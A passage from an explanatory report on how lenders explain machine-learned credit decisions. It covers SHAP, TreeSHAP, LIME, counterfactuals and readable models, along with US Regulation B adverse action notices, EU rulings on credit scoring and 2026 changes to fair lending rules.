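- **Additivity.** If a score is the sum of two models, each fact's share is the sum of its shares in the two. An auditor can therefore check an ensemble of several hundred trees one tree at a time.

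The example also shows why no other rule satisfies the axioms. The scores in the first table are sums of five effects: 10 points for U, 20 for M, 5 for H, a bonus of 20 when U and M coincide, and a bonus of 5 when all three do. Symmetry requires each bonus to be split equally among the facts that produce it, and the dummy axiom gives the other facts no share. By additivity, utilisation receives the sum of its shares, 10 + 10 + 1.7 = 21.7 points.

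Splitting joint effects equally is a convention, though many people find it natural. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, told 34 people that having both a fever and a cough raised a patient's risk from 20 to 80, and asked them to divide the 60 points between the symptoms. The most common answer was an equal split, but some people gave more to one symptom.

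Several competing methods of feature attribution existed before *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP. The paper added a property called consistency, which means that if a model changes so that an input has at least as large an effect in every combination of inputs, that input's share of the credit must not fall. An auditor who compares this year's model with last year's depends on this property. Lundberg and colleagues show how an older tree method violates it. One tree gives a risk of 80 to patients with both fever and cough and 0 to everyone else. A second tree adds 10 points for anyone with a cough. With equal numbers of patients in each combination of fever and cough, the older method lowers the credit for cough from 40 to 25, although cough matters more in the second tree. SHAP raises it from 30 to 35.

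### Four choices before SHAP gives a number

Shapley's formula requires a value, v, for every subset of inputs. To calculate these values for a real model, an analyst has to choose a reference, a way to fill in absent inputs, an output scale and a method of computation.

The 60-point gap depends on the reference applicant. Suppose another team at the same lender compares the applicant with approved customers who also use most of their card limits. Utilisation now matches the reference, so its share is zero, and the gap shrinks to 50 points, of which missed payments get 42.5 and short history 7.5. Neither team has made an error, and the model and applicant are the same, but one team ranks utilisation second and the other does not list it. The choice of reference therefore matters when the lender has to print its reasons.

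*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) uses real applicants with passing scores as references. It tries two ways of choosing them and notes that Shapley's rule requires neither. Recalibrating the model can also change who counts as passing. *RelShap* (2026) reports that the choice of reference data has a negligible effect as long as the data follow the same distribution as the training data. That result applies to swapping one random sample of customers for another, but not to choosing between all customers and approved ones, because those groups differ by design.

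When an input is absent, the model still needs a value for it. The analyst can draw values from random people in the reference population, which breaks the correlations between inputs, or from people who resemble the applicant on the known inputs, which keeps the correlations. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) calls the first approach interventional and the second observational.

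Interventional values break the correlations between inputs, which means scoring people who cannot exist, such as a 20-year-old with 15 years of credit history. Observational values keep the correlations, but can give credit to inputs that the model never uses. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. When they included body mass index in the observational calculation, it received a share because it correlates with the model's inputs, although the model had no access to it. Observational values also spread credit between inputs that the model does use. In a linear model with weights of 2 and 3, where both inputs are one unit above average, the interventional shares are 2 and 3. If the inputs have a correlation of 0.8, the observational shares are 2.4 and 2.6.

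For explaining a refusal, Chen and colleagues prefer the interventional version. They trained a default model on loans from the lending platform LendingClub, ranked each applicant's inputs by share, and reset them to the average one by one. Predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This result was almost guaranteed, because resetting an input to its average in a linear model changes the score by exactly its interventional share. Their preference is still sound, because a refused customer wants to know what the lender's model did. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, go further and argue on causal grounds that breaking the correlations is the right way to drop a feature in general. Observational values are still useful in an audit because they can reveal that a model relies on stand-ins for a sensitive characteristic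 that its developers left out.

Each feature's share of the gap depends on the output scale. Many classifiers compute log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of default, and then convert them into a probability, and an analyst can divide either quantity among the features. Suppose that ten points in the example equal one unit of log-odds and that the reference applicant has a 1.8% probability of default. The applicant's probability is then 88%. In points, U, M and H account for 36%, 53% and 11% of the gap. In probability, they account for 41%, 51% and 8%. The ranking is the same on both scales here, but with other interactions it can change.

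The number of input combinations doubles with each added input. Three inputs need 8 model runs per reference applicant and twenty need more than a million, which Sarpong and Commey treat as roughly the limit for exact computation. The credit models in *Conditional Weight of Evidence* stay below that limit because their developers group related inputs into six blocks, which takes 64 runs. Grouping makes the explanation less detailed, so a block for revolving credit can get a large share without showing whether the cause was a high balance or a low limit.

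When a model has more inputs, analysts usually sample the combinations of inputs and the reference cases, so the explanation varies with the sample. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, repeatedly explained the same predictions from the same neural network, drawing 100 new reference cases each time. On a large dataset of borrowers, the top-ranked input differed in 42.9% of the pairs of runs. On a small German credit dataset, it stayed the same about 96 to 97% of the time. Using more reference cases can help but takes more computing time. Explaining 9,000 borrowers once, with 100 reference cases, took about 24 hours on one graphics processor.

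Explanations that vary less between runs are not necessarily more accurate. Hwang and colleagues also condensed the reference data into representative clusters, which made repeated runs agree far more often. For a decision tree, however, the top three inputs then differed substantially from those computed on the full data in 89% of comparisons, against 6% with random samples. Similarly, fixing the random seed lets a validator reproduce the lender's explanation exactly, but the random sample behind it is just as arbitrary.

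### TreeSHAP

Lundberg and colleagues found a way to compute Shapley values for models made of decision trees without sampling combinations of inputs. The slow version of the algorithm walks down a tree once for every combination of known inputs. Where the tree splits on a known input, the algorithm follows the applicant's branch. Where it splits on an unknown input, the algorithm follows both branches and weights each by the share of training cases that went that way. The value of the combination is the weighted average of the scores at the ends of the branches.

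TreeSHAP makes one recursive pass through each tree instead of evaluating every combination of inputs separately. At each branch, it records the proportion of combinations of each size that would reach it, because Shapley's weights depend on size. At the end of each branch, it uses these proportions to calculate how much of the score there to attribute to each input. Because Shapley values are additive, it can then sum the results over all the trees.

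For a model with T trees, at most L leaves per tree, M inputs and a maximum depth of D, Tree SHAP reduces the running time from order TL2^M to order TLD². Lundberg and colleagues explained a prediction from a model with 1,000 trees of depth ten and 100 inputs in 0.08 seconds. This is fast enough for a lender to explain every decision it makes, and rerunning the procedure gives the same numbers.

"Exact" here means free of sampling error. The analyst has still chosen a reference, which is the set of training cases that passed through each split. TreeSHAP also has an interventional version, which fills in absent inputs from a dataset the analyst supplies. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two versions give different shares whenever inputs are correlated, as income and credit limit usually are. A validator cannot recompute the explanation if the lender's file lists only "TreeSHAP" as the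 method.

### LIME and counterfactual search

LIME fits a simple model to a complex one around a single case, such as one applicant. As Lundberg and Lee describe it, the analyst represents each input as on (the applicant's own value) or off (a substitute). The software generates variants with different inputs off and runs the complex model on each. It then fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to variants close to the applicant and penalising complicated fits, and uses the coefficients as the explanation.

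If an analyst gives all eight combinations in the three-fact example equal weight and applies no penalty, the coefficients for U, M and H are 21.25, 31.25 and 6.25. These are close to the Shapley values, but the fitted model gives the applicant 52.5 points instead of 60. LIME's usual weights are rules of thumb, whereas Lundberg and Lee proved that only one weighting makes this kind of regression return Shapley values. They named the resulting method Kernel SHAP. With three facts, it weights the six partial combinations equally and requires the fit to be exact for the combinations with no facts (0 points) and all three facts (60 points).

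The width of the neighbourhood can determine whether a feature appears to matter in a LIME explanation. Suppose a model adds 20 points to an applicant's risk score once her credit utilisation passes 60%, and hers is 65%. If the analyst fits LIME to variants within two percentage points of her utilisation, the fit shows no effect from utilisation. If the variants range over 20 percentage points, it shows a large one. The narrow fit correctly describes the effect of a small change, but it would mislead her about why she was refused.

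An applicant can't work out from these shares what to change. Missed payments have a share of 31.7, but without them her score would fall by 45 points, from 60 to 15. Without high utilisation it would fall by 35, and with a long history by only 10. If the lender accepts anyone up to 30 points above the reference, fixing either the missed payments or the high utilisation would have been enough. The Court of Justice suggested that this kind of answer might satisfy CK.

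Counterfactual search finds such changes automatically. If x is the applicant's record, f the model and c the cut-off, the software looks for a record x′ that is as close to x as possible while f(x′) is at or below c. It may try changing one input and then pairs, or start from an accepted customer's record and move it step by step towards the applicant's. The analyst has to define "close", for example by deciding whether one missed payment is a bigger change than €2,000 of card debt. The analyst also has to set which inputs may change and in which direction, or the software may suggest impossible changes, such as becoming younger. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 counterfactuals per person, which shows how many different answers these settings allow. A counterfactual also describes the model on the day of the decision. It may not hold when the applicant returns, because paying off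 her card from savings changes two inputs and the lender may have a new model by then.

| Method | Question it suits | Settings an auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | How much did each input contribute to the gap between this score and a reference? | Reference, treatment of absent inputs, output scale, algorithm, sample size, random seed |
| LIME | Which inputs move the score for cases close to this one? | Substitute values, neighbourhood width, number of variants, penalty, random seed |
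| Counterfactual search | What change would have altered the decision? | Cut-off, distance measure, inputs allowed to change, search procedure, number of answers |

### Readable models

A scorecard needs none of this machinery because its table of points is the model. Its weakness is coarseness, since everyone in the same band gets the same points. A generalised additive model (GAM) replaces the bands with a curve for each input:

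$$g(\mathrm{E}[y \mid x]) = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_d(x_d)$$

Here g is the output scale, typically log-odds for a yes-or-no outcome, and β₀ is the average prediction on that scale. A validator can plot each curve to see, for instance, the age at which the model starts to add risk. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) treats scoring systems as a special case of linear models, which are a special case of GAMs.

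Microsoft Research's explainable boosting machine is a GAM that learns its curves from boosted trees. In each round, the software fits a very small tree on a single input to the remaining errors, then moves on to the next input. After thousands of rounds, it adds up the trees for each input to get that input's curve. The finished model is a set of lookup tables, and the contributions it gives for an applicant are the numbers it used to score her.

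Explaining an individual decision with a readable model still requires a reference point. Developers usually centre each feature's curve so that its average over the data is zero. A contribution of +0.4 is therefore 0.4 above the average contribution in the data. A lender that wants to compare an applicant with approved customers instead has to subtract those customers' average contribution from each curve.

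A plain GAM also cannot represent the bonus of 20 points for U and M together. Developers can add a term for the pair, as explainable boosting machines allow, but *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) describes how this makes the model harder to interpret. The 20 points belong to two inputs jointly, so the score no longer splits into one contribution per input. To state separate reasons, a lender would have to divide the pair term by some convention, such as Shapley's equal split. A single plot also no longer shows an input's whole effect. In a model of bicycle rentals, the hour's effect was spread over one curve and seven two-dimensional surfaces.

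The alternative in that paper gives an input several curves and a simple condition for choosing between them. For example, the hour can have one curve for working days and another for days off. On the bicycle data, this closed 83% of the gap in error between a plain GAM and one with pair terms. In a study, 25 participants answered questions more accurately from these plots than from the surfaces.

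Monotonic constraints can make less readable models easier to defend. A constraint might require that, with everything else equal, an additional missed payment never lowers the risk score. When the software builds a tree, it rejects any split that would break this rule and limits the splits below each accepted split so that they can't break it either. XGBoost and LightGBM, two widely used packages for boosted trees, offer this as a setting. A validator can test a constraint by changing one input and rescoring, and the lender avoids having to give a good payment record as the reason for a refusal. However, the model is still a sum of hundreds of trees, and the developers must know the right direction for each constraint. Credit utilisation may not suit one if people who never use their cards turn out to be riskier than people who use them a little.

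### Rudin's case for readable models, and the objections

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018; journal version 2019) makes the best-known case against post hoc explanation. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that explaining black boxes is likely to perpetuate bad practice and could cause serious harm, and that developers should build models that are interpretable from the start. Her central argument is that a post hoc explanation cannot be completely faithful to the model. If it matched the black box in every case, it would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the black box. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and a borrower who is refused a loan cannot tell whether her explanation is one of the wrong ones.

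The three-fact example gives this some support. The shares of utilisation and short history add up to 28.3 points, but the model adds only 15 for someone with just those two facts. SHAP shares divide up one applicant's score and don't predict anyone else's, but a customer or a judge may well read them as predictions.

*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) doubts that a black box is ever necessary for a high-stakes decision and recommends always trying to build an equally accurate interpretable model. It adds that many teams never try. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose a comparison with simpler models, which would reveal the teams that had not tried to build one.

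A readable model shows exactly how it reaches its predictions, but it may still mislead people about the world. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) found that different training algorithms can produce equally accurate GAMs that contradict one another. GAMs that used only a few inputs could miss patterns in the data and treat rare groups unfairly. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) presents the range of similarly accurate GAMs as an opportunity to choose one that suits the user. That range is also a risk in an audit, because a lender can choose the version with the most presentable curves, much as it could choose a convenient explanation for a black box. Unlike the choice of explanation, however, the choice of GAM determines who gets credit, so an auditor can test its consequences.

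Readability also does not guarantee disclosure, because a firm can plead trade secrecy for a scorecard as well as for a neural network.

### What readability costs in accuracy

Older evidence suggested that readable models often lose little accuracy on tabular data (rows of cases and columns of named inputs). *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites a finding that simple models often reach more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones, and advises developers to start with a simple model and measure the gain from each increase in complexity. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) repeats the common view that explainable boosting machines are about as accurate as XGBoost, but does not test it.

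*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets. Explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, performed best at predicting a quantity. No method led consistently at choosing between two classes, as in predicting default, and the characteristics of a dataset did not help predict which would do best. A bank therefore has to test several readable models on its own loans. The study compared readable models only with one another, so it does not measure how much accuracy a bank would lose by avoiding a black box, though it cites an earlier comparison by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against a general trade-off between accuracy and readability.

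Black-box models have also improved. TabArena, a public benchmark, ranks models for tabular data on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead corresponds to ten expected wins for each loss (*TabPFN-3*, 2026). *TabArena* (2025) ranked the best model only 37 points ahead of LightGBM when both were tuned and ensembled. By November 2026, the leaderboard in *TabAbax* (2026), which covers 51 datasets, put the leading model 547 points ahead of LightGBM. The new leaders are tabular foundation models, which are neural networks pretrained on many tables. They take a bank's past cases as part of their input.

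Elo counts wins regardless of margin. TabArena also reports how much lower the best method's error is than a given model's, averaged over datasets. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a developer's report on its own model, includes a comparison in which this gap was 12.4% for LightGBM and 2.1% for the new model. A common measure for credit models is the AUC, the chance that the model rates a random defaulter as riskier than a random customer who repaid. If error is one minus the AUC, a 12.4% reduction would raise an AUC of 0.80 to about 0.82. That could be worth a lot of money on a large loan book if the gain held on the bank's own data and survived a change in the economy, but a leaderboard cannot establish either.

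TreeSHAP works only for trees, so a bank that moves from boosted trees to a foundation model loses its fast, exact attributions and must use sampling or gradients instead. Earlier findings that GAMs were about as accurate as boosted trees do not show that GAMs are as accurate as foundation models. A bank that follows Rudin's advice now has to compare the two, and a bank that ignores it needs stronger evidence for its explanations.

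### Images and text

Scorecards and GAMs depend on inputs that mean the same thing in every case. "Missed payments" does, but the pixel at row 120, column 80 may show a rib in one chest X-ray and lung in the next, so a radiologist would learn nothing from a curve for that pixel. What an X-ray shows also depends on combinations of many pixels. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that GAMs lose performance when interactions among many inputs dominate, and that decision trees do not outperform neural networks on very large datasets with poorly defined features.

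Post hoc methods also work on images, but the choice of reference is harder to justify. Testing every combination of pixels is impossible, so LIME groups neighbouring pixels into patches and replaces a patch with the average of its surroundings. For neural networks, analysts often use Integrated Gradients instead. It moves in a straight line from a reference image to the real one and records how sensitive the output is to each pixel at each step. It then multiplies each pixel's average sensitivity by the amount the pixel changed to get that pixel's share. As with Shapley values, the shares add up to the difference between the outputs for the two images, and an analyst can display them as a heat map.

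The reference image is often entirely black. Any pixel that is also black in the input gets an attribution of zero, even if it affected the network's prediction. A collapsed lung appears as a dark area on an X-ray, so a heat map computed this way could leave the most important region blank.

Rudin argues that interpretable models could replace black boxes in some computer vision tasks too. Prototype-based classifiers, for example, compare an image with typical examples. A clinician can inspect these examples and judge whether they are good ones, but still has to trust the network's measure of similarity.

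Text is already divided into words, but a word's effect depends heavily on context. When LIME removes "no" from the phrase "no evidence of tumour", the meaning reverses, so "no" may get a large share of the attribution, although it carries no medical information by itself. A word can also change the meaning of another several paragraphs later, and an additive model has no term for that interaction. Grouping words into phrases helps, but the analyst must then decide where each phrase begins and ends, and the shares change with the grouping.

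## From model output to the reasons given for a credit denial

When a US lender refuses credit, it has to tell the applicant why. A lender that uses a complex model therefore has to turn numbers, such as the share of the model's output that SHAP assigns to each input, into a few phrases in a letter called an adverse action notice. European applicants usually have to ask for an explanation, but they may get a fuller one.

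### The US duty to give specific reasons

The duty to give reasons for a credit denial comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a 1970s law against discrimination in lending. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements it through Regulation B. A lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must either state its reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The same duty applies when a lender closes an existing account or worsens its terms, unless the change affects substantially all accounts of that class.

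The reasons given for a credit denial must be specific and include the principal ones. Under Regulation B, as quoted on the compliance forum BankersOnline, it is not enough to say that the applicant fell short of the lender's internal standards or did not reach a qualifying score. The official commentary, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to "relate to and accurately describe" the factors the lender actually considered or scored. A lender must disclose the real factor even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan, as in the commentary's example of a car's age.

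The CFPB issued two circulars on how these duties apply to complex models. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) concluded that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if this leaves it unable to give specific and accurate reasons, as ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022) reported. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) said that lenders may not rely on the checklist of common reasons in the agency's sample forms when none of its entries accurately describes why they refused someone.

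Neither circular is still in effect. The CFPB withdrew both on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents (*Withdrawn Guidance*). In the withdrawal notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), the agency said that it wanted to issue guidance only where this was necessary and reduced compliance costs, that it was cutting back enforcement, and that nobody had a strong claim to have relied on the documents. It said many of them went beyond the statute, but identified no error in either circular.

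The withdrawal removed no legal requirements, because the CFPB had stated in the second circular that its circulars impose none. ECOA still requires lenders to give reasons. The first circular's conclusion also follows from Regulation B itself, since a lender that must state specific reasons for every refusal cannot comply if it cannot identify the reasons for its model's output. Lenders have lost some official examples. The CFPB may also become less active in protecting applicants, as it intends to limit its own enforcement to what statutes require and points to the other federal agencies and the states that share its powers.

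### Which part of the system refused the applicant

A lender that uses a machine-learned model typically scores the applicant, attributes the score to the inputs, groups related inputs, ranks the groups, translates them into standard phrases, cuts the list to about four reasons and sends the denial letter. Each step can make the letter untrue even if the model works as intended.

The first risk is explaining the wrong decision. Many lenders combine a model with fixed rules and human review, and the commentary ties the reasons to whichever part the applicant failed:

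- If a rule refuses her automatically, for example because of a bankruptcy, the lender must disclose that factor.
- If the model refuses her, the reasons must relate only to factors that the model scored.
- If she passes the model and a loan officer refuses her, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed, even if the model used the same facts.
- If her score falls in a grey band and an officer then refuses her, the reasons must come from both.

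Software that runs SHAP on every refused application will produce plausible reasons in all four cases, including for people the model would have approved. Before looking at any attribution, a validator should therefore check that the lender's records identify which component caused each refusal.

A denial can also be based on wrong data, such as an income figure that a language model misread. The applicant can spot the mistake if the letter cites "insufficient income", but not if it cites her "financial profile".

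### One applicant, two references

Suppose a model's risk score rises by 0.5 points for each percentage point of card utilisation and by 10 points for each missed payment. An applicant uses 80% of her card limit and has missed two payments, so her score is 60. Because the two effects add up, each feature's Shapley share is its weight times the applicant's distance from the reference on that feature.

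| Reference | Utilisation | Missed payments | Share of utilisation | Share of missed payments | First reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicant | 60% | 0.5 | 0.5 × 20 = 10 | 10 × 1.5 = 15 | Missed payments |
| Average approved applicant | 30% | 0.2 | 0.5 × 50 = 25 | 10 × 1.8 = 18 | Utilisation |

The first printed reason differs between the two rows, although the model and the applicant are the same. Both rows are correct. The first row explains why she scored worse than a typical applicant, and the second explains why she scored worse than a typical approved applicant.

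The commentary describes two acceptable methods for a scoring system, both of which find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below an average. One uses the average of all applicants, as in the first row, and the other uses the average of applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark. Any other method with substantially similar results is also acceptable.

The second row matches neither method in the commentary exactly, because the average approved applicant may have passed comfortably. Suppose the lender accepts scores of 30 or below, and applicants who only just passed average 50% utilisation and 0.4 missed payments. The shares are then 15 for utilisation and 16 for missed payments. Both methods in the commentary would put missed payments first, while the comparison with all approved applicants would put utilisation first. A lender could argue that its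 results are still substantially similar, since both factors appear either way. That argument fails if the model has many factors and the choice of reference determines which ones appear in the letter.

Neither ranking shows the applicant how to get approved. Without the missed payments, her score would be 40, and the lender would still refuse her. If she cut her utilisation to 20%, her score would be 30, and the lender would accept her. A letter that lists missed payments first is accurate, but it draws her attention to the factor that could not have changed the outcome on its own. Regulation B requires lenders to give reasons for a refusal but not to explain how to get approved, so a lender that wants to explain this also needs a counterfactual search.

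### Grouping and ranking the inputs

Credit models often contain several versions of the same fact. Suppose missed payments contribute 15 points to a denial, while utilisation across all cards contributes 8, utilisation on the fullest card 7, and the number of cards near their limit 6. If these are ranked separately, missed payments come first and the three near-duplicates fill the rest of a list of four reasons. Grouping the three puts utilisation first with 21 points and leaves room for two more reasons.

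Grouping inputs usually gives the applicant a better letter, but it can hide a reason. Suppose a group called "credit history" contains recently opened accounts, which add 12 points of risk, and an old first account, which removes 10. The group's net share is 2, so it drops off the list of reasons, although the new accounts were one of the largest factors against the applicant. Under the commentary, a lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason. As a safeguard, the lender can rank the inputs both individually and by group, and have someone review the cases where the two lists differ.

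The ranking may depend on chance. Hwang and colleagues often saw the top-ranked input change between runs, so a lender that samples its reference cases could send identical applicants different first reasons on the same day. The lender could reduce the problem by treating factors with nearly equal shares as tied.

The lender should rank only the inputs that counted against the applicant. If the software sorts inputs by the size of their effect on the score and ignores the direction, it may list a long employment record as a reason for denial even though the record lowered her estimated risk.

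### Reason codes and the limit of about four

A reason code is a standard phrase linked to one or more model inputs, such as "delinquent credit obligations". A lender can use a table of these codes to keep thousands of letters consistent, but converting a faithful attribution into a code can produce a false statement.

Lenders still may not tick a checklist reason that is merely similar to the real one, even though the CFPB withdrew the circulars, because the circulars were quoting Regulation B's commentary on the sample forms. If no listed reason fits, the lender has to change the form, or tick "other" and write in the real reason. In the commentary's example, a lender that considers references only from banks and other deposit-taking institutions should write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references".

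The CFPB's examples were more demanding. If an algorithm denied someone credit because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not have satisfied the agency, even if the lender believed that the profession mattered because of future earnings. If a lender cut a customer's credit limit because of where she shopped, "purchasing history" would probably have been too vague, and the lender might have had to name the type of shop or goods. A court can no longer rely on the circular, but it could reach the same results from the requirement that reasons be specific and accurate.

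Lenders have the most difficulty with inputs that scorecards never had. A model that reads bank transactions might use the variation in a customer's weekend spending, which a scorecard's code table doesn't list. If someone assigns this input to "income insufficient for amount of credit requested", every letter that uses the code for it will give the wrong reason, and no statistical test of the attribution will detect the mistake. A validator has to read the table line by line, and can check for each entry whether the input could get worse without the printed reason being true of the applicant.

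An accurate reason may still tell the applicant little. Under the CFPB's commentary, a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against her, so it can state "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. Most people can guess that, but the direction is harder to guess for utilisation if a model also penalises people who never use their cards.

Regulation B sets no number of reasons. The limit of four comes from the commentary, which says that more are unlikely to help the applicant. If ten factors counted against an applicant, with shares of 8, 7, 6, 5, 5, 4, 4, 3, 2 and 1, the first four would account for 26 of the 45 points, or 58%. The fifth is as large as the fourth, but an arbitrary tie-break keeps it out of the letter. The commentary sets no threshold for a "principal" reason, so whether the fifth qualifies is a matter of judgement. An auditor could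 at least ask lenders to record how much of the gap their printed reasons cover, and look more closely at refusals with low coverage.

The letter may also have to contain a second set of reasons. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that used a credit score from a consumer report must disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent credit inquiries. These factors explain the credit bureau's score, not the lender's decision, and under the commentary, disclosing them does not satisfy ECOA. A lender that copies them into its own reasons may end up explaining the bureau's model instead of its own.

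### Tests of explanation tools on credit models

FinRegLab, a US non-profit research organisation, and researchers at Stanford's business school ran an early test of whether explanation tools could support adverse action notices, the letters that give applicants the reasons for a credit denial. The study, with results published in 2022 and 2023, covered tools from seven companies and open-source methods, on credit models ranging from logistic regression to boosted trees and neural networks. For these notices, the researchers checked whether changing the inputs identified by a tool moved the predicted risk more than changing inputs picked at random.

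Some tools passed this test even on complex models, but none was best for every purpose. Different tools could identify different inputs for the same applicant, partly because credit data contain a lot of overlapping information. The study suggests that lenders can find the inputs that actually drive a complex model's refusals. It does not settle the later steps, because a lender that has found those inputs can still choose an odd reference point or a bad reason code. It also predates the tabular foundation models that now lead the accuracy rankings.

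Newer work focuses more on the settings. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* uses passing applicants as references, which is closer to the commentary's pass-mark method than using the whole population. But it groups inputs into six blocks, which are too coarse for a denial letter. A lender that gave "revolving credit" as a reason would invite the objection that the CFPB raised against "purchasing history", so it would need a second step to find which input in the block was responsible.

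### The European route to an explanation

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people subject to certain fully automated decisions can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. In credit, one firm often calculates the score and another refuses the loan, and each can say the other is responsible for explaining the decision.

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on credit scoring in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit bureau. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA about her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise,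 the court reasoned, the bureau would have no duty to explain the score, and the lender would not have the information to do so.

Under the judgment, the legal test is whether the lender in fact draws strongly on the score. A lender that refuses nearly everyone below a certain score does so, whatever it writes in its policy documents about human judgement. An auditor can check this by counting how often loan officers depart from the score and in which direction.

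In the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* judgment of February 2025, the judges held that CK was entitled to a plain account of how the firm had scored her. They also considered an Austrian provision that generally denied access to information if disclosure would endanger a trade secret. They held that national law may not decide that conflict in advance, because the supervisory authority or court must weigh the interests in each case. A trade secret can therefore limit what the customer sees, but it does not prevent an independent check.

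The applicant in the worked example would get different letters under the US and European systems. A US lender would send her the reasons "missed payments" and "credit utilisation" without being asked, or at least tell her that she could ask for them. If she asked, a European lender could tell her that it would have accepted her at 20% utilisation. This would be more useful to her, and easier to test because an auditor can change one input and rerun the model. But most people who are refused never ask, so the US system reaches many more of them.

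Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a right to obtain from the deployer of a high-risk system clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR right, this right does not require the decision to be fully automated, so it can cover a decision by a loan officer who weighs a model's score against other evidence. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

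A bank that answers an Article 86 request has to describe the officer's part in the decision as well as the model's. An attribution covers only the model, so the bank also needs a record of why the officer agreed with the score or overrode it. The date Article 86 starts to apply may be disputed, because it is in a different chapter from the high-risk duties that the Digital Omnibus postponed but depends on the classification of credit scoring as high-risk, which for practical purposes starts in December 2027.

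### Colorado's rules on automated decisions

Colorado tried to combine the US notice with some of the European rights. Its 2024 AI statute, as first passed, required organisations that used high-risk AI to give people the principal reasons for an adverse decision, including how and how much the AI contributed and the types and sources of data it processed. It also gave people the right to correct wrong data and appeal the decision. Legislators postponed the statute in 2025, before it took effect. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr, the state had published draft regulations on automated decision-making technology by 24 September 2026.

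Draft rules are not binding, but the 2024 text indicates what a lender might have to add to its pipeline. Regulation B covers the factors behind a denial but does not require lenders to name the source of each one. To meet a duty like Colorado's original one, a lender would have to keep every input linked to its source through grouping and coding, so that "insufficient income" could be traced to a payroll record, a bank statement or a data broker's estimate.

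### Searching for proxies after the April 2026 rule

Lenders also use explanations to check whether a model treats groups differently, for example through a proxy, which is an input that stands in for a protected characteristic such as race. Suppose applicants from one ethnic group use 70% of their card limits on average and everyone else uses 50%, with the same number of missed payments. In the worked example's model, the first group's average risk score is 10 points higher, and utilisation accounts for the whole gap.

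Until July 2026, Regulation B gave this calculation a clear legal use. Under the effects test, or disparate impact, a neutral practice could be unlawful if it disproportionately harmed a protected group, whatever the lender intended. The lender could defend the practice by showing that it met a legitimate business need that less unequal means could not reasonably meet as well. Attributing the gap to the model's inputs showed the lender which ones to examine. The lender could then look for another model that predicted default about as well with a smaller gap. FinRegLab's study found that automated searches for such models worked better than dropping individual inputs, which suggests that attribution is better for finding a disparity than for fixing it.

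The CFPB removed the effects test from Regulation B in a rule issued on 22 April 2026 and effective 21 July. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, an analysis by the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group that opposes the rule, sets out the old and new wording. The regulation now states that ECOA does not provide for the effects test, and that neutral criteria are a violation only if they function as proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people based on protected characteristics. The rule left the provision on adverse action notices unchanged.

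An explanation of a model is weak evidence of intent. It can show that utilisation or a postcode drives a gap between groups, but not why someone chose that input. Under the new wording, an examiner needs to know who proposed the input, what they knew about its effects and which alternatives they rejected, so development records matter more than attributions. An attribution becomes more important if it is dated, because it can show what the lender knew before it changed the model. If a lender's own report identified an input as a close stand-in for race and the lender then gave it more weight, a plaintiff could cite the report as evidence of intent. The lender would answer that knowing about an effect is not the same as intending it.

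A lender worried about such a report could decide not to run the analysis, and would then also miss proxies that make its model worse at predicting default. This risk may be greatest for complex models with hundreds of inputs, where people are unlikely to notice a proxy by reading the code.

Other laws still give most lenders a reason to check for disparate impact. *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, notes that state fair lending laws and the Fair Housing Act may still impose liability for it. The Fair Housing Act covers mortgages and other credit tied to homes, and the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that it allows disparate impact claims. For cards, car loans and personal loans, much depends on the state. NCLC reports that New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that unequal effects may break state law, and Ballard Spahr reports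 that Illinois has enacted a disparate impact standard for credit decisions. A national lender therefore has to use one model that meets the strictest standard, or build separate models and explain the difference.

Federal supervisors, by contrast, are scaling back fair lending oversight. Cooley notes that the OCC has removed references to disparate impact from its guidance and deferred fair lending exams.

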